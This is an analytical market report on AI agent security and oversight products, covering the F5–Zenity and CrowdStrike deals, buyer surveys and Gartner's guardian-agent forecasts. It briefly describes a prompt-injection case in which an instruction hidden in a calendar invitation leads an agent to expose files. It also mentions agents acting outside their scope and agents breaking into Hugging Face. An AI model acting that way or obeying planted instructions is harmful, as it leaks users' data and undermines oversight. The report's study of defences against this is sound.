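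Mergers cut the number of large international audit firms from eight in the 1980s to five in 1998. One of the five, Arthur Andersen, collapsed in 2002 after auditing the failed energy company Enron. In 2018 the remaining four audited 97% of the 350 largest companies on the London Stock Exchange. A multinational needs an auditor with staff in dozens of countries, which few firms can offer.

Making financial audits compulsory has not guaranteed good work. In 2023, US inspectors found that auditors had gathered too little evidence to support their opinion in 46% of the audits reviewed. The inspectors deliberately pick riskier audits, so the rate for all audits is probably lower, but it is still a poor result for a profession that has had detailed standards for decades. If governments made agent audits compulsory, the big four accounting firms would be obvious competitors to AI specialists. They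 already sell security services, and Deloitte had 18.1% of that market in 2025, according to BriefGlance's summary of Gartner's figures, *Deloitte Extends Lead in Global Security Services with 19% Revenue Growth*.

### Care's comparison with fraud detection

Jonathan Care, who leads AI research at KuppingerCole and earlier defined the fraud detection category at Gartner, thinks agent security is developing as fraud detection did. In an interview for *Several AI security market categories are headed for bigger platforms* (Zorz, 2026), he recalls that fraud at first fell between the payments, risk and IT teams, and none of them owned the budget. Vendors sold partial answers. One product recognised the customer's device, another applied rules, and a third looked for unusual behaviour. A market formed when buyers realised that they had to combine these signals and decide on each transaction as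 it happened.

Care sees the same scattered products in agent security and expects the lasting category to be software that decides in real time what an agent may do, based partly on who it is acting for. For the invoice agent, such a product might allow a $9,400 payment to a known supplier but stop the same payment if the supplier's bank details had changed that morning and the employee who requested it had no authority over payments.

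The comparison fits online fraud better than card fraud. Falcon was scoring card payments in 1992, so the decision engine came early in that market. But experience in the card business supports Care's emphasis on context. According to cards Karten cartes, criminals have long been able to work out the rules in fraud systems and avoid them. A fixed limit on an agent's payments has the same weakness.

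Care expects several other products to become features of larger ones:

- *Model scanning*, which checks an AI model's files for malicious code or known weaknesses.
- *AI bills of materials*, which list the models, data and software inside an AI system.
- Most of *AI posture management*, which looks for unsafe settings and excessive permissions.
- Separate *prompt-injection detection*, which looks for planted instructions.

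Care thinks the first three belong in cloud security, data security or software development platforms. Gateways and the model providers' own safeguards would absorb prompt-injection detection.

Other security markets mostly support this division. Vulnerability scanners resemble posture management, since both produce lists of weaknesses for someone else to fix. Gartner expects spending on vulnerability management to grow by 15.7% in 2026, but Software Strategies Blog found that all three publicly traded specialists were falling short of that rate. Qualys grew by 11% and Tenable by 9.5%, while Rapid7 shrank by 2.5%. According to the blog, endpoint and cloud platforms are probably winning the rest of the new spending. CrowdStrike and SentinelOne, whose products can stop an attack in progress, are growing faster than their own segment.

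Platforms are also absorbing data posture management, but Cyera shows that a strong specialist can sometimes grow large in such a category. According to Coen, IBM bought Polar Security and Rubrik bought Laminar in 2023, and Proofpoint agreed to buy Normalyze in 2024. Cyera, which Stiennon calls the leader in the field, grew by 115% in a year and reached a reported valuation of $9 billion.

Zeltser compares each part of an AI system with what security firms already protect. Existing vendors extended their products to cover AI-generated code and training data, which resemble the code and data they already protected. The data an agent handles while running, the coordination of agents, agents' identities and the model itself were less familiar, and start-ups formed to secure them. Zeltser's view matches Care's on decisions at runtime but gives specialists in model security a better chance. That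 chance may be temporary, because Cisco has already bought Astrix, one of Zeltser's examples of a new AI security firm.

Care's prediction also implies better prospects for containment products than for monitoring products. According to Forrester's *RSAC Innovation Sandbox 2026* (2026), the judges of a prominent start-up contest at the 2026 RSA security conference chose Geordie AI, which finds a company's agents and shows what they are doing. Forrester favoured Realm Labs, which watches models as they run. By Care's reasoning, products like these would need to control what agents may do as well as observe them.

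Even if the category survives, independent companies may not own it. Deciding whether to approve an agent's payment depends on knowing who authorised the agent, and companies often keep that information in an identity system such as Microsoft's. Fraud vendors had an advantage because they could combine data from many banks, merchants and devices that no single supplier controlled. An agent specialist has a similar advantage only with customers that use several platforms.

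### Counting agent failures

Fraud is frequent, and victims usually report it. PYMNTS's *Bots Turn Identity Into a Real-Time Test* reports that businesses lose nearly $100 billion a year to fraud and to opportunities missed because of poor identity checks, and that large companies wrongly flag up to 3.3% of legitimate users. These are broad estimates, but each bank can calculate its own figures from its payments.

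Serious agent failures may be too rare for that. Suppose one containment product stops a share p₁ of incidents and another stops p₂. For an 80% chance of detecting the difference, with a 5% risk of seeing one that isn't there, a buyer needs roughly this many incidents for each product:

n = 7.84 × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

If the products stop 60% and 80% of incidents, n is about 80 incidents per product. A bank with 500 fraudulent payments a day could collect enough cases for both products in a few hours, though it might wait weeks for customers to report them all. The invoice company, with a 20% chance of a serious incident each year, would need about 400 years to collect 80 incidents.

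Surveys do not fill the gap. Ping Identity (2026), which sells identity software, repeats IBM's finding that 13% of organisations have had AI-related security breaches. The figure does not measure the number or cost of incidents at each organisation, and a breach of an AI system need not involve an agent doing anything wrong. Some failures also go unnoticed. A cardholder will complain about a strange payment, but an agent may read a confidential file it does not need without anyone finding out.

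Companies can count some agent errors, however. An invoice agent that handles 50,000 bills a year might pay a few hundred of them twice or in the wrong amount, and the accounts department can add up the cost. Vendors could sell products that prevent such errors the way they sell fraud detection. Preventing a deleted database or a leaked customer list would be much harder to price, because such an event might happen once in ten years.

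A test with planted invoices can also produce many results quickly, but it covers only the tricks the testers thought of, whereas a bank's fraud records come from criminals trying to get past the current system.

The other way to get enough cases is to combine them. If 400 companies like the invoice company reported every serious incident, they would have about 80 a year. Banks built up shared fraud data this way, but they had many more cases and less to hide in each one. A vendor with thousands of customers could collect agent incidents without asking companies to publish them. This currently favours the largest platforms, such as Microsoft's.

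## Acquisitions, funding and product sales

Large vendors took about five years to buy most of the leading cloud access security brokers. They are moving faster with companies that sell AI oversight products. F5 agreed to buy Zenity in December 2026, four months after Zenity raised $125 million to expand as an independent company.

| Buyer and target | Date and price | What the target sold | Where it went |
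|---|---|---|---|
| F5, CalypsoAI | September 2025, $180 million | Attack tests and filters for AI systems | F5's AI security products |
| Check Point, Cyata | February 2026 | Finding agents and controlling their permissions | A security suite |
| OpenAI, Promptfoo | March 2026 | Attack tests for AI applications | OpenAI's platform for business agents |
| Cisco, Astrix | 2026 | Control of the accounts and keys that agents use | A network and security suite |
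| 1Password, Apono | 2026 | Temporary access permissions | A password and access manager |
| Anaconda, Enkrypt AI | 2026 | Attack tests and filters for AI systems | A platform for data and AI programmers |
| F5, SurePath AI | 2026 | Showing how employees use AI | F5's AI security platform |
| CrowdStrike, Fiddler AI | November 2026, reportedly about $400 million | Testing and monitoring of agents | CrowdStrike's security platform |
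| CrowdStrike, Dreadnode | November 2026, reportedly about $100 million | Simulated attacks on agents | Falcon Guardian, CrowdStrike's agent security product |
| F5, Zenity | December 2026, about $700 million | Monitoring and containment of agents | F5's AI security platform |

An earlier round of purchases took place in 2025, when most of these products protected chatbots and models. Palo Alto Networks bought Protect AI, SentinelOne bought Prompt Security and Check Point bought Lakera.

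Most of the buyers already sold security or networking products, but 1Password and Anaconda did not. A company's password manager or programming toolkit may therefore now include some protection for agents. Astrix, Cyata and Apono all controlled what software or people are allowed to access, which fits Care's view that the lasting product will be one that determines what an agent may do and for whom.

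AI developers are also making acquisitions. Kovacs (2026), in *Cybersecurity M&A Roundup*, counted 37 security deals in October 2026 and listed Anthropic and Cohere among the companies that announced significant ones. A developer that owns a testing tool can include it with its agents at little extra cost. But it would then be testing its own products, so customers that want an independent opinion or use several developers' models still have a reason to buy from another company.

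### Why F5 wanted Zenity

F5 sells software and equipment that sit in the path of traffic to a company's applications. Zenity sells software that monitors and contains agents by connecting to the systems on which they run. It lists a company's agents, the tools they can use and the data they handle, and flags excessive permissions, such as the ability to change a database that an agent only needs to read. According to *F5 to acquire AI agent security specialist Zenity for $700M* (Deutscher, 2026), administrators describe forbidden behaviour in ordinary language and the software turns the description into rules. It checks every action against those rules, and can block the action or shut down the agent.

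F5's product chief, Kunal Anand, argues that F5 and Zenity each have half of what customers need. In an example that Otto reports, an attacker hides an instruction in a calendar invitation. The agent reads it and exposes files, taking only steps it had permission to take. F5 can stop traffic but lacks information about what the agent is supposed to be doing. Zenity has that information, but Anand says it can enforce its rules only "to the extent of its integrations".

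At the invoice company, F5's software might let through a correctly formed request to pay $9,400. Zenity's might identify this agent as one that should only draft invoices, but be unable to block the payment if the accounting supplier offers no connection for that purpose. Together, the two products could identify the bad payment and stop it if the request passed through F5's software.

Anand was explaining a purchase, so he had a reason to describe Zenity as incomplete without F5. But specialists do have the weakness he describes, because the platform vendor decides what they can connect to. F5 also plans to train Zenity's detection models on F5's traffic records, which Zenity could not have collected by itself.

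Zenity is F5's third purchase of this kind in about 15 months. CalypsoAI added attack tests and filters. SurePath AI added a way to see which AI tools employees were using, and Entrepreneur India's *F5 Acquires SurePath AI, Launches AI Security Platform for CISOs* describes how F5 uses that information to set what its testing and filtering products look for. F5 said Zenity would cover uses that its existing technology still did not. The purchases suggest that customers want several functions together, and that a start-up selling one of them has to build the others, find partners or sell itself.

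### What F5 is paying

F5 puts the price of acquiring Zenity at about $700 million, while Globes' *F5 to acquire Israeli cybersecurity co Zenity for $900m* (2026) reports $750 million in cash and $150 million in shares. Part of the gap may be shares that F5 will give Zenity's employees to retain them, which EconoTimes' *F5 Plans to Acquire Zenity for Approximately $700 Million* (2026) treats as additional to the $700 million. Those shares would not explain the whole gap, since Globes' cash figure alone is $50 million higher than F5's price. The lower price is the better guide to what Zenity is worth, because the retention shares pay for future work.

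Investors valued Zenity at $500 million in August, four months before the F5 deal, so F5 is paying a premium of $200 million, or 40%. Zenity's revenue has tripled in each of the last two years, according to FinTech Global's *Zenity lands $125m as AI agent security race heats up* (2026), and the company expected to triple it again in 2026. Revenue that triples in a year grows by about 44% in four months, so if Zenity kept up that pace, F5 is paying roughly the same price per dollar of revenue as the August investors did. The premium by itself is therefore weak evidence of a bidding war.

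F5 expects Zenity to add $20 million to its revenue in fiscal 2027. The $700 million purchase price is 35 times that forecast, but the forecast covers only six to nine months of revenue. F5 expects to complete the deal between January and March 2027, and its fiscal year ends on 30 September (F5, 2025).

| Deal closes | Months covered | Implied yearly revenue | Multiple at $700 million | Multiple at $900 million |
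|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 January | 9 | $27 million | 26 | 34 |
| Mid-February | 7.5 | $32 million | 22 | 28 |
| 31 March | 6 | $40 million | 18 | 23 |

F5 is therefore paying about 18 to 26 times the yearly revenue it expects from Zenity in 2027. Zenity's revenue at the time of the agreement was probably lower. Suppose it was running at a yearly rate of r in early December 2026 and keeps tripling every year. The revenue that F5 receives between times a and b, measured in years from then, is

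r × (3ᵇ − 3ᵃ) / ln 3

For a deal that closes on 1 January, a is about 1/12 and b about 10/12. Setting the result equal to $20 million gives r = $16 million. For a deal that closes on 31 March, r is $21 million. On these assumptions, F5 is paying 34 to 45 times Zenity's revenue at the time of the agreement. If Zenity's growth has slowed, the multiple is lower, but the company is also less promising.

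CrowdStrike has agreed to pay $43.9 billion for Zscaler, about 16 times Zscaler's revenue of about $2.7 billion in the year to July 2025. F5 is paying a higher multiple of revenue for Zenity, a much smaller company, because it expects Zenity to grow much faster.

The purchase will reduce F5's profit at first. *F5 to Buy AI Agent Security Startup Zenity for $700 Million* (Faisal, 2026) reports that F5 lowered its forecast of adjusted earnings for fiscal 2027 from between $18.00 and $18.30 a share to between $17.25 and $17.55, a cut of 75 cents, or 4.1% at the midpoint. F5's results for the third quarter of fiscal 2026 imply that it has about 57.5 million shares (F5, 2026), so the cut amounts to roughly $43 million. F5 expects to give up about two dollars of profit in fiscal 2027 for each dollar of revenue from Zenity. The cost includes integrating the two products, and F5 does not expect its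 profit margin to start growing again until fiscal 2029.

At the same time, F5 raised its revenue growth forecast by one percentage point, to between 9% and 10%. One point is about $35 million at F5's current size, so Zenity's $20 million accounts for a little over half of the increase. F5 attributed the rest to a clearer view of its own business in 2027.

For F5 to earn 8% a year before tax on its $700 million purchase, Zenity would have to make $56 million in annual operating profit. At F5's recent operating margin of 35%, that takes $160 million in revenue, or four to six times the yearly rate implied by its forecast. Zenity would reach that in less than two years if its revenue kept tripling each year, or in about three and a half to four and a half years if growth slowed to 50%. F5 could also gain if Zenity's product helps it keep customers for its older products, but that benefit would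 not appear in Zenity's revenue.

### Demand, fear or weakness

A high price can mean that customers are already buying a product in large quantities, that the buyer is afraid of being left behind, or that the specialist's owners doubted it could survive alone. Some evidence supports each explanation in F5's case.

FinTech Global reports that most of Zenity's customers are among the world's largest companies, and that its oldest customers include many of the 50 largest in the United States. But $27 million to $40 million a year is not much revenue from such a group. At the $15 per user per month that Microsoft charges for Agent 365, that would cover only about 150,000 to 220,000 employees, and a few very large companies together employ that many. Zenity may charge differently, but the comparison suggests that many of its customers have bought protection for only some of their agents or staff.

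F5 also seems to be spending ahead of demand. When it bought CalypsoAI, it expected the company to have no material effect on its revenue. In October 2026 F5's shares fell by about 20% in a day after it forecast slower revenue growth and lower margins (Bishop, *F5 stock suffers worst day in more than a decade*, 2026). F5 said then that it would double the number of specialists selling AI security and more than double its marketing of those products. Five weeks later it cut its profit forecast for fiscal 2027 to account for the cost of buying Zenity. F5 may be spending this way because customers keep asking for agent security, or because its older business is slowing and it needs something new to sell.

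Zenity does not appear to have run out of money. About $10 million of the August round went to existing shareholders, according to CTech's *Zenity raises $125 million Series C*, leaving about $115 million for the company. If each of its 260 employees costs $250,000 a year and revenue stays at $20 million, the new money alone would last about two and a half years. When the round closed, a partner at Norwest, the lead investor, told SecurityWeek that Zenity was "in pole position to emerge as a category leader".

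Zenity's owners may have sold because the price was good, because they decided they could not match the sales forces of Microsoft and CrowdStrike, or both. Either way, the sale weakens the case that independent sellers will survive several contract renewals. Gartner had named Zenity the frontrunner in agent governance in April, and if a specialist with that ranking, fast growth and new funding chooses to sell, weaker ones will probably find it harder to stay independent.

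### CrowdStrike buys some parts and builds others

CrowdStrike's purchase of Fiddler AI and Dreadnode followed a similar plan. The Wall Street Journal put the total price at $495 million. Fiddler probably accounts for about four-fifths of that, according to *CrowdStrike to acquire cybersecurity startups Fiddler AI, Dreadnode for reported $495M* (Deutscher, 2026).

Developers use Fiddler to test an agent before they launch it. The software tries different models and settings to find the least risky combination, and when a test fails, it shows which step of the agent's reasoning went wrong. Once the agent is running, Fiddler's own models filter its inputs and outputs, which the company says adds less than 80 milliseconds to each request. Dreadnode tests agents by attacking them with more than 100 techniques, and looks for weaknesses in the servers that connect agents to their tools. It ranks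 the problems it finds so that staff can fix the worst first.

On the same day, CrowdStrike announced its own containment feature, AI Kill Switch, which lets an administrator shut down an agent, cut off its network access and prevent it from restarting. CrowdStrike could add this fairly easily because its software already runs on customers' laptops and servers. It bought the harder parts, which are knowing how an agent is likely to fail and explaining why it did. This complicates the case for containment specialists, because a platform can stop an agent altogether without buying a specialist's judgement. It may still have to buy that judgement to decide which payment to block.

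Dreadnode's work is close to the hostile testing in an audit. As an independent company, it did not profit directly from selling fixes for the weaknesses it found. Under CrowdStrike, its findings will lead to recommendations in Falcon Guardian, and CrowdStrike sells products that act on such recommendations. This conflict of interest makes the tests less useful as evidence for an insurer or a regulator, even if they are sound, and leaves some room for companies that sell only testing.

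CrowdStrike's agreement to buy Zscaler is about 60 times the size of the Zenity deal, but it is weaker evidence about the market for agent products. Zscaler checks whether a person or program may connect to a particular system. In *CrowdStrike agrees to buy Zscaler for $43.9 billion in network security expansion* (Otto, 2026), CrowdStrike's chief business officer, Daniel Bernard, says the company controls what an agent does on a device and now needs to govern "where the agent travels" as well. Most of Zscaler's business is controlling the connections of employees and ordinary software, so the deal might have made sense even without agents.

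The deal matters to specialists mainly because of how CrowdStrike will sell. The company plans to offer both sets of products under one contract, and about 8,000 Zscaler customers do not yet buy from CrowdStrike. Once a customer has signed, it may be able to add an agent monitor just by changing an existing order, while a specialist has to go through a new security review and negotiation. The combined company would have more than $10 billion in annual recurring revenue, according to *CrowdStrike to Acquire Zscaler in $43.9 Billion Deal* (Lennon, 2026). Bernard says other software makers will still be able to build tools that work with the platform. They would then depend on CrowdStrike for their connections, as Zenity depended on agent suppliers.

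The deal needs approval from regulators and Zscaler's shareholders. The companies expect to complete it in the second half of CrowdStrike's 2028 fiscal year, which means August 2027 at the earliest. Specialists won't compete with the combined sales force before then.

Other large security companies are also making acquisitions. Proofpoint has agreed to buy the data security company Varonis for $6.3 billion, and Palo Alto Networks announced in November that it would buy the AI start-up Applied Compute for $4.5 billion. As suppliers merge, start-ups have fewer possible buyers, but those buyers are larger and can afford to pay more.

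### What investors are betting on

Investors are still funding new specialists. AIR Security has raised $50 million and Rein Security $25 million. In the third quarter of 2026, investors made fewer but larger investments in security companies. Zenity's round fits that pattern. It brought the company's total funding to about $185 million, about two-thirds of which arrived in one month. If this pattern continues, a few specialists will have enough money to build a full set of products, and the rest may have to sell early.

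A funding round is poor evidence that a market will be stable, because investors don't need most of their companies to survive. Suppose a fund puts $10 million into each of ten agent-security start-ups. Eight fail, one returns $20 million, and the last returns $150 million when a platform vendor buys it. The fund has turned $100 million into $170 million, even if none of the ten is still independent.

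Vertex Ventures, an early investor in Zenity, bought in when the company was worth $15 million in 2021, and Globes expects Vertex to make 20 to 30 times its investment from the sale. Returns like this will attract more money to start-ups that platform vendors might want to buy. Funding could therefore keep rising even as hardly any specialists stay independent for long.

Funds connected with SoftBank, Hitachi and LG were among the investors in Zenity's last round (Gordon, 2026, *SoftBank, Hitachi, LG back Zenity’s $125 million Norwest-led round*). SoftBank's telecoms company is also a Zenity customer. Its purchase and its group's investment are not independent signs of demand, because a large customer that likes a product may well invest in its maker. The customer's experience with the product still has some value as evidence.

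### Sales that have not yet faced a renewal

Revenue is better evidence of demand than funding, because customers are paying for something they intend to use. But rapid growth can hide customers who leave. For example, two vendors could each grow from $10 million in revenue one year to $30 million the next. The first might keep all its customers and add $20 million from new ones, while the second loses half its original revenue to cancellations and adds $25 million from new customers. Both could announce that their revenue tripled, but only the first would have shown that customers want to keep the product.

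Zenity's growth also means that most of its sales are recent. If revenue triples in a year and contracts are yearly, no more than a third of revenue can come from contracts that have been renewed even once. If revenue also tripled the year before, no more than a ninth can come from contracts renewed twice. Some large customers have stayed longer, which is encouraging. But Zenity began by securing business applications that employees built without writing code, so its oldest customers may first have signed up for something other than agent security.

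Evidence of demand is even harder to find in the results of large vendors. CrowdStrike and Zscaler's $10 billion in recurring revenue includes protection for laptops, cloud systems and office networks. A customer that renews a suite may value the agent monitor or may never have switched it on. As large vendors absorb more specialists into their suites, outsiders will lose the separate revenue figures that could have shown whether demand exists.

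Microsoft's separate price for Agent 365 gives some evidence of demand for oversight, since customers choose to pay $15 per user a month for it. The price depends on the number of users, not the number of agents. A company with 100 licensed employees pays $18,000 a year whether they run ten agents or a thousand. More agents would bring Microsoft no extra revenue from that customer, and a specialist would find it difficult to charge the same customer for every agent it watches.

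## Buyer surveys and spending forecasts

Researchers can ask customers how much they value the agent monitor inside a large suite, which sales of the suite do not show. Surveys from 2025 and 2026 give a fairly good idea of how many companies run agents. They provide less information about how many control their agents properly, and very little about which have set aside money to do so.

### Who runs agents

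Gartner (2025) surveyed 2,501 chief information officers (CIOs) and other technology executives in May and June 2025, across all regions and both the public and private sectors. Of these, 17% had deployed AI agents and another 42% planned to do so within 12 months, according to *Gartner Market Guide for Guardian Agents (Feb 2026)*, a summary of Gartner's guide written for security staff.

Gartner got very different answers from other groups at about the same time. In a webinar poll of 147 CIOs and heads of IT on 19 May 2025, 24% had deployed fewer than a dozen agents and 4% had deployed more (Gartner, 2025). Gartner (2025) also surveyed 360 managers of business software, at organisations with at least 250 employees, about "some form of AI agents" and about agents that need no human oversight.

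| Who answered | What they reported | Share |
|---|---|---|
| 2,501 technology executives | Had deployed AI agents | 17% |
| 147 CIOs and heads of IT at a webinar | Had deployed at least a few agents | 28% |
| 360 managers of business software | Were piloting, deploying or had deployed some form of agent | 75% |
| The same 360 managers | Were considering, piloting or deploying fully autonomous agents | 15% |

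The webinar result has a margin of error of about seven points, so chance alone does not explain why it is higher than 17%. People who attend a webinar are probably more interested in its subject than their colleagues are. The gap between 75% and 15% comes mainly from the wording of the questions. Many of the companies in the 75% were only running pilots or had agents that wait for a person's approval, so a vendor of containment products that quoted that figure as its potential market would probably be overstating it.

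Of the 125 people who said in the webinar poll what the agents do, 52% named internal work such as IT, personnel and accounting, and 23% named work for customers. The invoice agent is therefore a fairly typical case.

### The same survey a year later

Gartner repeated its large survey between May and July 2026, this time with 2,002 executives (Gibson, *‘Volume is not value’ when it comes to AI*, 2026). The share with agents had risen to 37%, and another 34% planned to deploy them within 12 months (Gartner, *CIO Planning for 2027*, 2026).

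If every executive with a plan in 2025 had carried it out, the share would have risen 42 points to 59%. It rose 20 points, so a little under half of the plans led to deployment. This measure is rough because the two samples contained different people, but it is useful for discounting other stated plans. Gartner describes the 2026 plans as "effectively doubling" deployment. At the previous year's rate of follow-through, the share would reach about 53% by mid-2027, rather than the 71% expected if all the plans were carried out.

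The repeat survey can't show how buyers reacted after OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, in July 2026. Many of the executives must have answered before they could have heard about the break-in.

Gartner's quarterly survey of business risks is better timed. In the third quarter of 2026, miscalculating AI strategy and losing out to competitors that use AI entered its top five emerging risks (Gartner, 2026). The second risk is a reason to deploy agents faster. Executives may also have become more worried about agents escaping human control, but that risk was not one of the new entries.

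### Who has controls

Most companies are dissatisfied with their controls. Only 13% of the 360 managers strongly agreed that they had effective governance for the risks of agents, and 74% saw agents as a new way for attackers to get in, according to IT Brief New Zealand. In a survey of 3,600 decision-makers, over half said they have AI that can act on its own, and 87% said their controls need to work better (Pogorelec, 2026, *87% say their AI controls need to work better*). The article's tags include Vanson Bourne, a research firm that technology companies hire to run surveys.

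A security chief could agree that controls need to work better without committing to buy anything. They could, for example, ask Microsoft to improve the controls their company already has.

Survey questions about events should be more reliable than questions about satisfaction, but the results can still be hard to interpret. The research firm EMA found that 65% of enterprises had seen agents act outside their intended scope (Mascellino, 2026, *65% of Enterprises Have Seen AI Agents Act Out of Scope*). That would include both an agent that read one folder too many and one that deleted a database. Like IBM's figure for AI-related breaches, the percentage doesn't show how often this happened or what it cost.

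In September 2026, Cequence, which sells security for applications and agents, found that nearly every enterprise in its research believed its agents had properly limited permissions, but only a third had checked, according to *AI governance gap*. If the EMA figure is even roughly right, many of the confident companies are wrong. That would be a good reason to buy monitoring, but companies that believe they are safe are unlikely to look for it. Cequence also has a commercial interest in publicising the gap. The same caution applies to a finding by BigID, a data security vendor, that only about 6% of organisations have an advanced AI security strategy, and a vendor can also choose what counts as "advanced".

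*Assuring a Responsible Future for AI* (2024), published by the UK's Department for Science, Innovation and Technology (DSIT), presents results from a survey of 1,347 business leaders in seven industries. DSIT, which commissioned the survey, does not sell products for overseeing agents, but it wants the country's AI assurance industry to grow. Only 44% of respondents felt comfortable demonstrating that their AI systems complied with existing UK rules. While 94% were familiar with compliance audits, only 35% were familiar with red teaming, in which testers attack a system to find its weaknesses. The survey predates most companies' agents, but it suggests that firms selling audits would need to explain their services less than firms selling simulated attacks.

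### Who has a budget

In Gartner's 2026 survey, executives expected funding for agentic AI (AI that acts through agents) to rise by an average of 31.8% in 2027 and their total IT budgets to grow by 3.7%. Money for controls on agents could come from the agent budget, the security budget or a business department's own funds, and many companies have not decided which. Gartner found that 73% of enterprises had no plans to write rules on who owns the costs of technology, even though more of it comes from outside the IT department. Jonathan Care recalled the same confusion in the early years of fraud detection, when no team owned the budget.

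Roughly 11% of organisations did not know what their function spent on AI in 2025, according to Gartner, so their answers to a survey question about the share spent on oversight would be guesses.

Pressure to cut costs could reduce spending on new products. In the 2026 survey, 58% of CIOs reported growing pressure to cut costs with AI, and 51% expected AI to make technology more expensive over its lifetime. Only 13% had seen significant value from AI so far. Companies may also hire people instead of buying software. Forty percent planned to increase their IT staff, and cybersecurity was one of the two areas with the most demand.

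Gartner estimates that less than 1% of what companies now spend on agentic AI goes to guardian agents, which supervise other agents.

### Gartner's forecasts in money

In June 2025 Gartner predicted that guardian agents would make up at least 10 to 15% of the agentic AI market by 2030. In its February 2026 guide, it predicted that they would take 5 to 7% of agentic AI spending by 2028 and "at least 6%" of the market in 2030, or more than $3 billion a year. Gartner roughly halved its 2030 forecast in eight months, and the new figures imply that the share will stop growing after about 2028.

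The $3 billion figure depends on a forecast by another research firm, MarketsandMarkets, that the whole market for AI agents will be worth $52.6 billion in 2030. Six per cent of that is $3.2 billion. The earlier forecast of 10 to 15% would give $5.3 billion to $7.9 billion.

Gartner's own forecasts are much larger. In October 2026 it predicted that companies would spend $999.5 billion in 2030 on agents built into other software, $78.1 billion on agents that work across several vendors' products, and only $12.6 billion on platforms for building their own agents, according to Software Strategies Blog's *Gartner forecasts agentic AI will overtake chatbot spending by 2027* (2026).

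| What counts as the agent market in 2030 | Size | Guardian agents at 6% | At 10 to 15% |
|---|---|---|---|
| Platforms for building agents (Gartner) | $12.6 billion | $0.8 billion | $1.3–1.9 billion |
| All AI agents (MarketsandMarkets) | $52.6 billion | $3.2 billion | $5.3–7.9 billion |
| Agents that work across vendors (Gartner) | $78.1 billion | $4.7 billion | $7.8–11.7 billion |
| Built-in agents and agents that work across vendors (Gartner) | $1,078 billion | $65 billion | $108–162 billion |

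The last row is inconsistent with Gartner's other forecasts. Gartner expects companies to spend $16.4 billion in 2030 on securing all AI, including models, data and agents. In the last row, spending on guardian agents alone would be four times that at 6% and up to ten times that at 15%.

Current revenue also supports one of the smaller market estimates. MarketsandMarkets' forecast for 2030, with its expected growth of 46.3% a year, implies that the whole agent market is worth about $11.5 billion in 2026, and 1% of that is $115 million. Zenity's revenue was perhaps $16 million to $21 million a year when F5 agreed to buy it. A leading specialist could plausibly have that much revenue in a young market worth $115 million or a little less. If guardian agents took close to 1% of the $208 billion that Gartner expects companies to spend on built-in agents in 2026, their sales would be about $2 billion,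 and Zenity would have only about 1% of them.

The choice of market also matters to buyers, who need to know what spending a percentage is based on. Microsoft's Agent 365 costs $180,000 a year for 1,000 employees. For that to be 5 to 7% of agent spending, the company would have to spend $2.6 million to $3.6 million a year on agents. It might easily reach that figure if it counted the full price of every accounting and sales program with an agent inside, but it might not come close if it counted only the agents it had bought separately.

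Gartner expects most spending to go on built-in agents. This hurts specialist monitoring vendors, because those agents often arrive in a software update that can include the supplier's own oversight tools. Outside monitoring is more clearly useful for agents that work across several vendors' products, but Gartner expects companies to spend only $347 million on those agents in 2026.

Gartner's July and October 2026 forecasts for securing AI were identical for the years they both cover, including $2.8 billion for 2026. Software Strategies Blog points out that Gartner may have confirmed the figures or not revisited them. Gartner's October forecast of 2027 spending on AI observability and governance, the tools that show what AI systems are doing, was 18.9% lower than its forecast from the previous December, although its forecast for agents had risen slightly.

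### Gartner's case for independence

Gartner thinks companies should own a separate layer of oversight that is independent of the platforms on which their agents run and covers all of them. Most platform vendors are adding guardian features to their own products, but these work only within the vendor's own cloud. If an invoice agent running on Amazon's cloud requests a supplier's details from a Salesforce agent, neither vendor can govern the whole exchange unless both have agreed to it. Gartner predicts that independent guardian agents will eventually overtake built-in ones in both capability and market share.

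Avivah Litan, the Gartner analyst who leads this research, expects the shift to guardian agents to hurt existing security vendors. Gartner predicts that by 2029, guardian agents will allow more than 70% of companies to drop about half of the security systems that now protect their agents (IT Brew, 2026, *Guardian agents are here and ready to disrupt the market*). This would let specialist vendors take over existing budgets, which is easier than persuading customers to spend more.

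The argument is weaker now that Microsoft's Agent 365 can list other vendors' agents, but listing those agents is easier than stopping them. Gartner counts a product as a guardian agent only if it keeps a traceable catalogue of agents, evaluates them continuously, and inspects and blocks their actions as they run. Many products that only monitor agents would not qualify, and audits by outside firms are a separate product, so these forecasts cannot be used to estimate demand for either.

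A vendor also doesn't have to be independently owned to be independent of the agent platform. F5 does not supply Zenity's customers with their agents, so after F5 buys Zenity, Zenity could still provide the separate layer Gartner recommends.

Gartner's advice on how guardian agents should work may limit what vendors can charge for them. Gartner recommends that the agents apply fixed rules first, then use statistics to look for unusual behaviour, and in most cases ask an AI model for a judgement only when these methods are not enough. For the invoice agent, a payment limit and a list of approved suppliers might settle nearly every case. The customer could then get most of the benefit from fixed rules, which are the easiest part of the product to copy.

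### The British market study

For its 2024 report, DSIT commissioned the consultancy Frontier Economics to measure the UK market for AI assurance, the government's umbrella term for testing, audit and certification. The study counted firms that supply tools for assessing AI systems and firms that offer advice, training and help with procedures. It left out charities, universities and other organisations that do not provide such services commercially.

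| Type of firm | Number |
|---|---|
| Specialists in AI assurance | 84 |
| AI developers | 225 |
| Diversified firms | 182 |
| In-house adopters | 33 |
| Total | 524 |

Together these firms employed about 12,600 people in assurance and generated £1.01 billion in gross value added, which is roughly what firms produce minus what they buy from other firms, and so is smaller than their sales. The specialists contributed £0.36 billion of this. An earlier government study had found only 17 specialists, which suggests rapid growth, though researchers may also have become better at finding them.

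The total overstates what independent sellers earn, partly because it includes companies that check their own AI in-house, which involves no sale. The number of sellers also depends on the definition. A year later, in the UK government's *Trusted third-party AI assurance roadmap* (2025), DSIT put the number of UK-based assurance firms at 161 and acknowledged that outside providers made up a relatively small part of the market.

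Assurance looks large compared with the UK AI sector as a whole. The UK government's *Artificial Intelligence sector study 2024* puts the sector's value added at £11.8 billion in 2024, so assurance was equal to almost 9% of it and the specialists to 3%. The 9% happens to fall within the 5 to 10% that Marius Hobbhahn borrowed from IT security. But Imperial College London dates the Frontier study to May 2024, so some of the study's data may be older than the sector figure. The sector doubled between 2023 and 2024, and against its 2023 value, assurance would be 17% and the specialists 6%.

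Frontier projected that the market would reach £6.53 billion by 2035 if it kept growing at the rate of the previous five years, about 18% a year, for 11 years. A young industry can grow that fast for five years because it starts from almost nothing, but it may not be able to keep up that rate for another decade.

The 2025 roadmap raised the figure to more than £18.8 billion if the country overcomes the barriers to widespread use of AI. Reaching that from the same starting point would take growth of about 30% a year. In June 2026, the trade body techUK quoted nearly £19 billion "if the right conditions are created" in *DSIT's AI assurance roadmap takes its next step*. The larger number describes what might happen if policy succeeds and is not an updated forecast.

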